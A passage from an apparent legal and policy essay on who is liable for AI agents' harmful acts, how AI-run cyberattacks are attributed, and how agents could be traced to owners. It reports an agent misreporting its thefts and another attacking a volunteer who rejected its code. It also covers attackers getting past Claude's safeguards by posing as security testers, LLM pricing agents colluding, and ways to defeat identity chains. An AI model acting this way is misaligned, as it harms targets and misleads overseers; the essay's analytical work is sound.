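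If the manager planned the crime, the manager is guilty and the three errand-runners are innocent agents. If the errand-runners suspected something and chose not to ask, they may share the guilt. But if the manager asked only for the likely bid and the AI agent devised the errands itself, no human planned the crime, so nobody can be convicted under the doctrine of innocent agency.

Krook works through five situations and asks in each whether four parties would be criminally liable, mostly under English law.

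| Situation | User | AI agent | Developer | Person hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent turns a lawful goal into a crime | No | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| User orders a crime | Yes | No | Possibly, if negligent | Depends on knowledge |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Several users give instructions | Depends on intent | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
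| Many agents instruct one another | Depends on intent | No | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

Of these 20 combinations, Krook counts one in which someone is clearly liable, ten in which liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine in which there is no liability, apparently including those marked "very unlikely". Five of the nine concern the AI agent's own liability, and the inability to prosecute a program is hardly a gap in the law. That leaves four of the 15 human combinations without liability. The count also doesn't show how often each situation arises, and the one clear "yes" may well be the most common.

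The first row is Version B, where Krook is probably too generous to the user. Krook treats a user who did not intend the crime as not liable, but some offences require only recklessness or negligence, and a user who suspected what was coming may have been wilfully blind. Krook is right about most hacking and theft offences, which require intent or knowledge.

Krook is too harsh on another point. Relying on a 1985 case, Krook would hold a user liable when an agent commits a bigger crime than the user asked for, if the user foresaw that kind of crime as possible. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *R v Jogee* (2016). Foresight is now only evidence from which a jury may infer that the defendant intended to help with the bigger crime.

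Krook wants Parliament to make users and hired people strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and to create a separate offence of knowingly getting around a model's safeguards. The second proposal is easier to defend, since someone who works to get around a safeguard has shown intent. Strict liability seems harsh for the person who delivered the parcel, who earned a few dollars and probably knew less than anyone else involved, but would often be the only one the police could find.

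### Judging firms by objective standards

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose holding firms that use AI to objective standards, which would avoid much of this inquiry into states of mind. The law could also presume that an actor intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions.

This works well for a civil claim in Version B. A reasonable researcher who was asked for a competitor's likely bid would not break into a server, so the agent's conduct falls below the standard and the firm pays. The manager's private thoughts hardly matter. The firm could object that nobody could have foreseen this particular route to the files. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that an agent's opacity and unpredictability should not defeat a claim in that way. Yao accepts that harm from badly behaved agents is foreseeable in general, but points out that a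 court must still decide how to divide the blame between a user and a developer.

Pricing is a much harder test. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices against one another in a simulated market. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could not exchange messages, but they learned to charge more than firms would if they were competing. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually raised their prices again.

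Such prices can last when rivals quickly match any cut. Suppose two petrol stations each make $10,000 a day at a high price and $6,000 at a low one. A station that undercuts the other makes $13,000 that day, a gain of $3,000. If the other station matches the cut the next day, the first makes $6,000 instead of $10,000, losing more than it gained. A program that learns by trial and error can learn that undercutting loses money without anyone explaining it.

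Language models do something similar. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer told models to set prices for long-term profit, and the models quickly settled on high prices. Prices were lower when the instructions added a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. "Maximise long-run profit" is an ordinary business goal, and a manager who wrote it would have no reason to think of a cartel.

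Customers of the two stations lose money just as they would from a cartel, but American price-fixing law requires an agreement. Firms generally break no law if they watch each other and keep their prices high without agreeing to do so. In 2015 David Topkins, an online poster seller, pleaded guilty to fixing prices on Amazon using an algorithm. The algorithm would have been legal if he had not first agreed the prices with other sellers.

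Ayres and Balkin's proposed objective standard can substitute for a missing state of mind, but it fails here because the missing element is an agreement. A court that compares the pricing agent with a reasonable human manager will find that the human could also have lawfully kept prices high. Presuming that the firm intended the high prices doesn't help either, because intending high prices is legal.

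A legislature could instead ban pricing programs that reward rivals for high prices and punish them for low ones, as the economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018. Investigators could test a program by feeding it a simulated price cut and watching its response. But firms in healthy competition also match rivals' price cuts, so the test would have to distinguish a brief punishment from an ordinary response. That seems feasible for a simple program, and much less so for a language model that behaves differently when one sentence of its instructions changes.

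### Whether a crime needs a guilty mind

Unlike making a careless firm pay compensation, punishment implies that somebody deserves condemnation. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a scrap dealer had taken rusting bomb casings from an air force range, believing the government had abandoned them. The US Supreme Court overturned his theft conviction because the jury had not been allowed to consider that belief. The court regarded the link between crime and a guilty mind as common to every mature system of law. By that principle, it would be wrong to convict a manager of theft merely because a program took someone else's property.

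The objection is right about theft but weaker against an offence of recklessness, which also requires a guilty mind. A manager who knows that an agent has broken into systems before, gives it hacking tools and lets it run unsupervised has made a blameworthy choice before the break-in happens. An offence of recklessly deploying an agent would hold the manager responsible for that choice rather than for theft.

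The law also punishes some people without much of a guilty mind. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a supermarket chain whose warehouse was infested with rats, because he had the authority to correct the problem and had not done so. But the fine was $250. Courts have tolerated such offences partly because the penalties were small, so they are a poor precedent for prison sentences.

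The issue is different for firms, because a firm has no mind of its own. American courts have been able to convict companies for their employees' crimes since a railway case in 1909. But the prosecutor normally has to find an employee who committed the crime, and in Version B there may be none. Under a British law in force since September 2025, a large organisation is guilty of an offence if someone associated with it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Prosecutors do not have to show that any director knew about the fraud.

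That offence would not apply to Version B, because it covers fraud, not hacking, and requires a person to have committed the fraud. A similar offence of failing to prevent an agent's break-in would suit the competing firm better than a charge of theft. It would punish the firm for its own decision to have no approval step, and a careful firm could defend itself by proving what precautions it took. Managers could still go to prison if they wanted the break-in, knew of it, avoided finding out or knowingly took the risk.

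## Proving who was behind an agent

Questions about control and intent arise only after investigators have found a suspect. In Version A of the port case, the ministry ordered the copying, so "the agent was not ours" is a lie, but the port operator's government still has to prove that. The proof has three links:

- **From the harm to the agent:** this particular agent copied the files.
- **From the agent to its operator:** a particular person or organisation was running it.
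- **From the operator to the principal:** the operator was working for the ministry.

Uncertainty builds up along the chain. If the government is 90% sure of each link, assuming the earlier ones hold, its confidence in all three links together is 0.9³, or about 73%. At 80% for each link, it is 51%, so a government can have decent evidence at every step and still be barely more than half sure that the ministry was behind the agent. If the operator is a contractor, the government also has to satisfy the control tests.

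### Evidence for each link

The port operator's records can show what the intruder did and when. They may also show that the intruder was software, since no person types several commands a second for hours. But victims rarely see which model an agent runs on. The model's provider can see the instructions, the agent's replies and the time of each step, and investigators can match these against the victim's records. Human hackers seldom leave such a full record of their work with an outsider.

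An agent's account of its own actions still needs checking. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes intrusions in which Claude sometimes reported stealing passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery. An investigator who trusted the log would count thefts that never happened. Csernatoni and Pawlak expect false signals of this kind to make attribution harder.

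Investigators trace an agent to its operator by following servers, customer accounts and payments, as the FBI did with QScan and QTRouter. Some of this evidence is weaker for AI agents. Software accesses a commercial model with an API key, a code that works like a password and determines which account is charged. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole such keys during break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so the billing records for that key would have led investigators to a victim.

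Analysts have also recognised hacking groups by their custom tools, which took time and money to replace. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation whose agents rewrote its malware whenever a security product detected it. Even so, Anthropic matched the operation to public reports about Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments trace to Russia's foreign intelligence service, and found that one of the human operators went by "JackPoterz".

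Evidence about the principal includes payments to the operator, the choice of targets and what happens to the stolen material. A human team has time for only a few victims, so its choice of targets reflects somebody's priorities. An agent can try a thousand organisations with little effort, which makes its targets weaker evidence, although the files that the operators decide to keep may still help identify the principal.

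Anthropic no longer treats skill as a reliable clue, because anyone can download a framework that links several agents and automates much of an attack. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports a case from Google in which a criminal planned, built and ran a mass password theft in under six hours, at a scale more typical of larger groups.

Human intelligence can bypass most of these problems. Dutch journalists reported in 2018 that their country's intelligence service had broken into the network of the group now called Midnight Blizzard and used a security camera to watch its members come and go. That kind of access can establish all three links at once. If AI agents let a ministry do the same work with fewer people, intelligence services will have fewer people to film or recruit, though each probably knows more.

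### The campaign that used Claude Code

Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025. The attackers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. They got the model to help by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences.

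Anthropic could see what Claude did and what its operators told it to do. It estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. But people chose the targets and approved the move from scanning to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords and the final selection of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes. The human approvals matter legally because a principal whose staff approved the break-in can hardly say that the agent acted on its own.

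The report blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group without setting out the evidence, but Anthropic gave some of it separately. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with earlier Chinese state operations and the targets fitted the aims of the Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence that Anthropic could not disclose. In December, Anthropic's Logan Graham told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that the company had "high confidence" in its conclusion and that the operators took lunch breaks on a Chinese schedule.

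The working hours are good evidence that people in China were running the agent, but weaker evidence of who employed them, because private contractors also keep office hours. The case against the state therefore depends mainly on the infrastructure and the targets, which outsiders could not check. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as server addresses that other organisations could look for in their own networks. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared these privately with firms and research labs. According to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*, China's foreign ministry said the company was making accusations without evidence.

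Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, also questioned why a Chinese state group would choose an American company that was likely to catch it when it could have used a private model. She suspected that the hackers wanted to be seen. Graham had a simpler explanation, that they probably chose Claude because it was good at coding and at working as an agent. Neither explanation rules out a state, but Saade's suggests that a group's apparent carelessness can be deliberate.

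### Taiwan and the French websites

Investigators knew less about the agents that broke into Taiwanese government systems in July 2026. The security firm Dream could not identify the model, so investigators had no provider to ask for records. Lee adds that the attackers built their tool from two open-source frameworks, compromised at least 85 accounts and then targeted the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies.

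Taiwan's digital ministry said there were "clear indications" that the attacks came from overseas but did not name a country, though it may have known more than it said. *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) reports that experts suspected China and that neither Taiwan nor Dream would confirm it.

It was reasonable to suspect China. Lee reports that Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted 2.63 million intrusion attempts a day against the island in 2025, and that a Taiwanese security firm found Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks with the help of open models. But that history is not evidence about this attack, and Taiwan would be an obvious target for anyone who wanted to frame China.

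Accounts of the attack also differ on how much the agents did. The chairman of the Taiwan Network Information Center believed it was the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack on a government. The ministry called it a "hybrid approach" that combined agents with conventional hacking. The degree of automation affects attribution because people working by hand leave investigators more evidence of their working hours, habits and mistakes.

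Google Threat Intelligence Group published the third case on November 16, 2026, in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Its analysts had found a system of agents that compared software before and after security updates, worked out what the updates had fixed and attacked machines that had not installed them. They believe this was the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. In *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, Otto (2026) explains that data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. Otto adds that Google described the hackers as Russian-speaking because the code contained comments in Russian, including one on where to enter API keys.

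Google named no group or state, and its evidence would not have supported naming one. The comments in the code were in Russian, but many people in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Israel speak Russian, and a language model can write comments in any language on request. Comments are also better evidence of who wrote the code than of who ran it. Within a day, the headline of Stevenson's *Google says Russian AI bots carried out first fully automatic cyberattack* (2026) described the bots as Russian on the basis of language.

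| | Claude Code campaign | Taiwan | French websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main witness | Anthropic, the model's provider | Dream, a security firm | Google, as an outside investigator |
| Harm to agent | Provider's records of the agent's work | Agent frameworks identified, model unknown | Agent system identified, with victims' data on its server |
| Agent to operator | Disguised network, office hours, holidays | "Overseas" | Russian-language comments |
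| Operator to principal | Targets, overlap with earlier state operations, undisclosed evidence | Nothing published | Nothing published |
| Party blamed | Chinese state-sponsored group | Nobody | Russian-speaking hackers |

### Companies as witnesses

In all three cases, a private company supplied most of the public evidence. Politicians relied on Anthropic's account almost immediately. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) cited the report in a letter asking the company to testify, and two US senators, Hassan and Ernst (2025), cited it in a letter urging the National Cyber Director to act. Neither letter added evidence that China was responsible. The International Court of Justice addressed a similar problem in *Nicaragua*, saying that many reports of a fact have no more value as evidence than the original if they all come from one source.

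The companies also have their own interests. Anthropic ended its report by recommending Claude for cyber defence, and Graham used the hearing to argue for keeping advanced chips from China. Google and Dream sell security services. The three cases were each described as the first of their kind, under slightly different definitions. But Anthropic was also admitting that criminals and spies could get past its safeguards, and it had little reason to invent that.

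In a 2005 case between Congo and Uganda, the International Court of Justice said it treats evidence from a single source with caution, prefers records made at the time by people with direct knowledge, and pays particular attention to admissions that hurt the side making them. By those standards, Anthropic's account is strong evidence of what Claude did but weaker evidence of who employed the operators.

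A provider also sees only the misuse of its own models, as Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* notes. The system Google found used both commercial models and models running on private machines, so no single provider could have seen the whole operation. Public reports will therefore tend to feature attackers who used American models and got caught.

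### Weighing the evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change an investigator's confidence in a claim. It is simplest with odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The investigator multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

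Suppose investigators start with a probability of 0.30 that the ministry's state was behind the theft at the port, which gives odds of 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.43. They then discover that the intrusion was highly skilled. If 80% of state operations and 20% of other attacks are that skilled, the likelihood ratio is 4. Multiplying the odds by 4 raises them to 1.71, a probability of about 0.63.

Now suppose that anyone can download tools that do the same work, so that 53% of other attacks reach the same level. The ratio falls to about 1.5, the odds rise only to 0.64, and the probability is about 0.39. From the same findings, the investigators should now conclude that the ministry's state was more likely than not uninvolved.

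Next, the investigators find code comments in the ministry's language. If 40% of the ministry's operations contain such comments and 10% of other attackers' do, the ratio is 4 and the probability rises from 0.39 to 0.72. But other attackers may plant comments to frame the ministry. If this raises their share from 10% to 20%, the ratio is only 2 and the probability rises to 0.56. The ministry may also learn what investigators look for and clean its code. If only 10% of its operations then contain the comments, while the other attackers' share stays at 20%, the ratio is 0.5 and finding the comments lowers the probability from 0.39 to 0.24.

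Attackers sometimes plant false clues. Malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained a fragment matching North Korean code. The security firm Kaspersky showed that the fragment was forged, since it did not fit the rest of the program, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Language models make some forgeries easier, such as comments in fluent Korean, and an operator can schedule an agent to run during Beijing office hours as easily as at any other time. Making all the clues consistent is harder. An attacker imitating the Claude Code operators would have had to match their infrastructure and targets as well as their working hours and lunch breaks.

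However, investigators can multiply likelihood ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose office hours, free weekends and a Chinese holiday each had a ratio of 3. Multiplying them would give 27, but all three point to an office job in China, and someone who already knows about the office hours learns little from the weekends. The combined ratio might be nearer 5. A private employer would also explain the pattern just as well as a ministry.

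### How much proof is enough

The port operator would face the lowest standard of proof in an ordinary civil suit, such as one against the competing firm in Version D. In most common-law countries, the operator would have to show that its account was more likely true than not. Judges seldom put numbers on this, but a probability of 0.63 would roughly meet the standard and 0.39 would not. A prosecutor would need proof beyond reasonable doubt.

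The International Court of Justice requires "fully conclusive" evidence when one state accuses another of something exceptionally grave. In the Bosnian genocide case, it applied this standard both to the crimes and to Serbia's responsibility for them. Stealing bid files is not that grave. The court has never said exactly how much proof lesser wrongs require, but it can demand strong evidence for those too.

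In 1988 a mine damaged an American warship in the Persian Gulf, and the United States destroyed Iranian oil platforms in response. Other mines from the same area had serial numbers in the same series as mines found on an Iranian ship. In its 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment, the International Court of Justice called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", noting that Iraq had also been laying mines. Investigators who identify an agent's software usually have weaker evidence than the United States had, because an open framework has no serial number and anyone may be using it.

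When a victim cannot reach the evidence, the court relaxes its requirements for the kind of evidence more than for the degree of certainty. In the Corfu Channel case, it accepted that Albania's exclusive control of its waters might keep Britain from finding direct proof, so it let Britain rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence. The inference still had to leave "no room for reasonable doubt".

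If the agent in Version A ran on the ministry's own servers, the ministry's state would hold the logs. The port operator's government could then ask the court for the same allowance and invite it to infer the ministry's role from server addresses, payments and the choice of files. It would probably get little help in obtaining the logs. Serbia blacked out parts of its defence council's minutes before the Bosnian case, and the court declined to order it to produce the full text. A state may therefore do better by keeping incriminating logs secret than by handing them over.

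No court checks a public accusation before a government makes it. The United Nations experts who agreed the 2015 cyber norms said that accusations against states should be substantiated, but this isn't binding. A government can name the ministry when it is only fairly sure. At a probability of 0.63, it would accuse the wrong party more than one time in three. That error rate may be tolerable if the accusation leads only to a protest. A government that then takes countermeasures does so at its own risk, because if it targets the wrong state, it commits a wrong itself.

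In American intelligence reports, "high confidence" describes the quality of the information behind a judgement, and analysts use separate terms such as "very likely" for the probability. Anthropic said it had high confidence that China was involved but gave no figure for the probability, so readers cannot tell which legal standard its evidence might meet.

### An international attribution body

An independent body could examine evidence that companies and governments will not publish. In 2017 Microsoft proposed an organisation in which experts from government and industry would investigate attacks by states. The same year, researchers at the American think tank RAND proposed a consortium of technical and academic experts with no governments as members.

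Chemical weapons investigations offer a partial precedent. In 2018 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons gave it the power to identify who had used such weapons in Syria. In 2020 its investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah, even though Syria had refused to cooperate.

Such a body would help most with complaints like Murray's. Anthropic could have shown it the withheld records in confidence, and the body could have reported whether they supported the company's conclusion. Governments without their own forensic experts could bring it their cases. Its findings would also be more credible than a rival's accusation, particularly to countries with no stake in the dispute.

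But chemical weapons leave traces in soil, bomb fragments and wounded witnesses, whereas the best evidence of who was behind a cyber operation is often secret intelligence. Governments would be reluctant to give this to a body whose members included the suspect's allies. Politics could also stop an investigation. In 2017 Russia used its Security Council veto to end an earlier inquiry into chemical attacks in Syria. Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations, so a body run by the UN might be unable to accept its complaint. RAND's consortium would avoid the veto and membership problems, but would have no power to demand records from anyone.

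A guilty ministry could also benefit from the body's caution. If the body found the evidence against the ministry suggestive but inconclusive, the ministry would present this as an acquittal. Allies that might otherwise have joined sanctions on the same evidence could wait. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky's model of deterrence predicts this effect.

The body could reduce this danger by reporting on each link separately. For the Claude Code campaign, it might confirm from the provider's records that Claude carried out the intrusions and that people in China were directing it. It might also say that it could not determine who employed them. Governments could then add their own intelligence about the employer. A body limited to technical findings would also be easier to set up, because states would not have to agree in advance to let it accuse them.

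## Making agents traceable to a person or firm

Investigators usually work backwards from the harm, through server records and payments. A government could instead require people to identify themselves before their agents act, much as drivers register their cars. Police can trace a number plate to the car's registered owner and question them, even if the owner was not driving. Several researchers have proposed an equivalent for AI agents.

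### A network with 17,000 owners

On Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, about 17,000 owners were behind 1.5 million agents, which is a rough measure of the problem. The count comes from the site's database, and Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how the security firm got into it within minutes in January 2026, using a key that anyone could read in the site's code. Moltbook set no limit on registrations, so one person with a short program could have added millions more agents.

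Even the smaller figure is uncertain, because an owner was an account with details such as an email address and an X handle, and one person can have several of those. The site also could not check that an "agent" was software, and people could post as one with a simple command. The database exposed the agents' API keys, so anyone who copied a key could post under that agent's name. If an agent had threatened somebody that week, its owner could have blamed a stranger, and that would have been hard to disprove. Moltbook closed the gaps about three hours after Wiz first made contact.

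### The agent that attacked a volunteer

A few days later, an agent called MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular software library for drawing charts. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the agent's account on GitHub, a site for sharing code, had proposed a small speed improvement. When Shambaugh turned it down, the agent replied with a link to the post, which accused him of prejudice. 404 Media quotes the agent's complaint that Shambaugh had decided AI agents "aren't welcome contributors".

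The AI Incident Database dates the incident to February 11, 2026 and lists the deployer as unknown. Shambaugh later reported that the operator had come forward. According to Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator did so anonymously and said they had supervised the agent very little and run it on models from several companies.

The public has an account of how the agent worked, but not the name of the person who gave it, who benefits if readers believe that the agent acted on its own. 404 Media calls MJ Rathbun an "alleged AI agent" and points out that much of the activity on Moltbook was clearly human. A person who wanted to insult a maintainer and blame a machine could have done the same thing.

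### Thin and thick identity

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) distinguish two ways of identifying an agent. **Thin identity** ties an agent's action to a human principal. **Thick identity** picks out the agent itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals. If the ministry's agent starts five copies of itself and one of them takes the port's files, thin identity requires knowing only that all six belong to the ministry, while thick identity requires deciding whether they are one agent or six.

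In the paper's main example, a user asks an AI assistant to speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends small open-source agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist. A log shows that something calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved the connection, but nobody admits to running it.

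Thin identity is hard to establish here because the name in the log is only text that any program could have written. The name might belong to the household's assistant, a mapping service that the agents consulted, or a criminal who set a trap. Each model also has its own supplier and records, and everyone involved has a motive to obscure their part.

Thick identity is even harder to establish. Two copies of the same model may work as a team, or they may compete because one user wants a flight to Istanbul and another wants one to Copenhagen. Several different models can pursue one goal together. An agent that runs for a year may end up with a new model, new instructions and new memories, and people do not agree on when it becomes a different agent. Researchers also cannot reliably read an agent's goals from its weights.

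Arbel and colleagues want thick identity because they think holding owners liable will not be enough. An owner may take every reasonable care and still fail to foresee what an agent does. The law punishes a shop worker who commits murder, whether or not it also holds the shop responsible. An agent needs money and computing power to reach its goal, so a penalty that takes these away should change its behaviour, even if it feels nothing. But the penalty has to fall on the right agent, because an agent whose acts are always blamed on another has no reason to stop.

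Thin identity, which links an agent's actions to a person or firm, matters far more for deniability than knowing which copy of the agent acted. If a ministry denies that any of six copies was its own, identifying the one that opened a file does not refute the denial.

### A company run by agents

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. A public registry would record its human owners. Its managing agent would hold a secret digital key and could issue more limited keys to other agents, for example letting one spend up to $100 and another only read files. A bank could check a key against the registry almost instantly, without deciding whether today's agent is the same one as yesterday's.

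A-corps would provide thin identity directly, because every signed act could be traced to a company and then to its owners. The paper predicts that thick identity will develop over time, because a managing agent that gives wide powers to agents with different goals will soon lose the company's money. Badly organised A-corps would go broke, and the survivors would behave more like single agents with consistent goals.

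An A-corp also could not avoid responsibility by claiming that a sub-agent had exceeded its authority or acted on its own, because the law would treat anything signed with the company's keys as the company's act. This rule would be harsh on a company if a thief used its keys.

The survival argument holds only if the owner wants the company to last. A ministry could set up an A-corp for a single theft and let it go broke the next day. The proposal would also give owners limited liability at first, which invites the kind of empty subsidiary a firm might use for risky tests. The proposal's answer is that courts could still hold the owners of an underfunded or fraudulent A-corp liable, and that legislators could remove the protection if it worked badly.

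A more basic weakness is that an unsigned act would not count as the company's, so a thief would not sign. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration would fail, partly because some businesses prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. They would eventually make registration compulsory for agents that act in public and require businesses to check for it. A business that failed to check might share liability for any harm the agent caused.

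### Following one request

Delegation can be made traceable without a new kind of company. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind buttons such as "Log in with Google". Suppose the competing firm in the port case behaves honestly and wants only the public tender documents on the port operator's website.

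1. **The firm identifies itself.** A manager logs in to an identity provider, a service that vouches for its users, and receives a signed statement of who the manager is. Only the holder of a secret key can make such a signature, but anyone can check it.
2. **The firm registers its agent.** The agent gets its own identifier, which can carry further information, such as what the agent is able to do.
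3. **The manager signs a grant.** It names the manager and the agent, and says that the agent may read the tender documents until six o'clock.
4. **The agent passes on part of the work.** It starts a second agent to download the files and gives it a narrower grant, for one folder and one hour. The second agent's identifier links back to the first.
5. **The website checks the chain.** It follows the signatures from the second agent back to the manager, confirms that no grant has expired or been withdrawn, and records the request.

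The fourth step draws on two other proposals. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving an identifier to each "instance" of a system, which is roughly one session with one user, and linking each instance to any others it creates. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) adds that no agent may pass on more permission than it holds, and requires services to check the whole chain of delegation, not just the last link.

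If the second agent requests the folder of confidential bids, the website refuses and records the attempt against the firm. This works best when the agent's permissions are a precise list of files and services that ordinary software can enforce. South and colleagues do not trust a model to enforce limits written in everyday language, because it may misread them or follow instructions planted by an attacker. They suggest that a model could translate the manager's words into a list for the manager to approve. People stop reading approval requests when they see too many, so the firm would have to reserve them for unusual cases.

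The grant would also help test the claim "we gave it a lawful goal", because it is a dated, signed record of what the manager allowed.

### Where a dishonest principal could break the chain

A ministry that wanted the confidential bids could interfere at almost every step. At the first step, it could have a contractor register the agent. The credential would correctly identify the contractor as the agent's operator, but the contractor's link to the ministry would be as hard to prove as before.

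The ministry could also use someone else's key. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) points out that a key doesn't prove who is operating an agent or which program is running. The Stuxnet worm, for example, carried valid signatures made with keys apparently stolen from two Taiwanese companies. *Binding Agent ID* would add a biometric check of the operator and a mathematical proof of which program ran. These checks would make stolen keys less useful, but the ministry could still hire someone to pass the biometric check.

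The trace is easier to break when one agent hands work to another. Chan, Kolt and colleagues admit that a user can copy one instance's inputs into a new instance by hand, leaving no record of the connection. The ministry's registered agent might read press releases, for example, and an official could then paste its notes into an unregistered agent to do the rest of the work.

Finally, the agent can avoid the identity check. It can log in to the port's file server with a leaked password, without presenting an identity credential. An identity scheme can therefore do little at the server under attack. It is more useful at the businesses whose services the agent needs before the attack, such as those that rent out servers, sell access to models or process payments.

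Chan, Kolt and colleagues give the example of a user whose agent creates several others to make scam phone calls. If the telephone company refuses to connect agents without identifiers, the police can follow the links from any one caller back to the user. They concede that the police might reach the same person by tracing internet addresses. The scheme may therefore only save the police time, though that matters when logs are deleted after a few weeks.

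### Standards and laws in 2026

Companies already have many of the parts needed to trace agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) lists protocols that connect agents to tools and to one another, newer versions of the login standards, and products such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID. These can show that an agent exists and that some system authorised it, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that authority was valid. The paper proposes an independent registry that would link every agent to at least one legal person and could cancel the agent's authority.

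Delegation makes agents particularly hard to trace. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) explains that an OAuth token works for one service, so it cannot link an agent's actions across several sites or link sub-agents to the agent that created them. *AI Identity* (April 2026) still found no technical standard covering a delegation from start to finish.

The law requires even less. *AI Identity* found no federal legislation on AI identity in the United States. The EU's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but not whose system it is. Under a similar law, Shambaugh would have been told only that MJ Rathbun was software, which was already obvious.

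### Ships and shell companies

Ships and companies have had registers for much longer, and people have found many ways around them. The law of the sea lets each state decide which ships may fly its flag, but requires a "genuine link" between the ship and the state. In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea decided that other states could not use this requirement to challenge a registration. An owner can therefore register a ship in a state that charges low fees and asks few questions. When the tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany that December, it was flying the Maltese flag. Its registered owner was a Maltese company held by two Liberian companies, whose real owner was an Italian living in London.

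Since 1987 ships have also had a permanent number that stays with the hull through every change of name, owner and flag. This is about as close as a register comes to thick identity, and ships are easier to identify than AI agents because they cannot copy themselves. Even so, operators of tankers carrying sanctioned oil have falsely claimed flags, and some have used the numbers of ships already sent for scrap.

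Company registers have often failed because nobody checked what people wrote in them. In 2013 a British businessman, Kevin Brewer, registered a company in the name of Vince Cable, the minister then responsible for company law, to show how easy it was. Brewer told the authorities, who later prosecuted him for the false filing. Britain did not require directors to verify their identity until November 2025. Arbel and colleagues note that many American states do not make certain companies disclose their owners, and since March 2025 the Treasury has exempted companies created in the United States from reporting theirs to the federal government.

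For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman emailed thousands of firms around the world that set up companies, posing as customers who wanted confidentiality. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification, and firms in tax havens asked for it more often than firms in rich countries. A registry of AI agents would have the same weakness if it relied on intermediaries who earn a fee for each registration.

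A badly run scheme can be worse than none. Chan, Wei and colleagues cite a 2009 study of TRUSTe, a company that awarded privacy seals to websites. The study found that sites with the seal were less trustworthy than sites without it. Dishonest sites had the most to gain from looking respectable, and TRUSTe often did not check them.

But the shipping record is also somewhat encouraging. A tanker with a false flag has trouble getting good insurance and risks detention when it enters a port. These obstacles come from the businesses and governments that a ship has to deal with, and the register helps them recognise which ships to refuse. A cloud company could likewise refuse an agent with no verifiable owner.

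### Lawful users and those outside the scheme

Many people have good reasons to stay anonymous. An employee might use an agent to send a journalist evidence of fraud, and a dissident might use one to run a news site. Chan, Wei and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the user's name and release it only under set conditions, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a card payment, where the shop sees that the card is valid but only the bank knows who the customer is.

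The intermediary's records would attract hackers and governments. A dissident would be little safer if the secret police could order the intermediary to hand over their name. In 2022 the EU's highest court struck down a rule that had opened company ownership registers to the public, because it intruded too far on owners' privacy. People with a legitimate interest can still ask for access. A similar legitimate-interest test would suit agents, with an independent court deciding whether the port operator's evidence of a break-in was enough to reveal a name.

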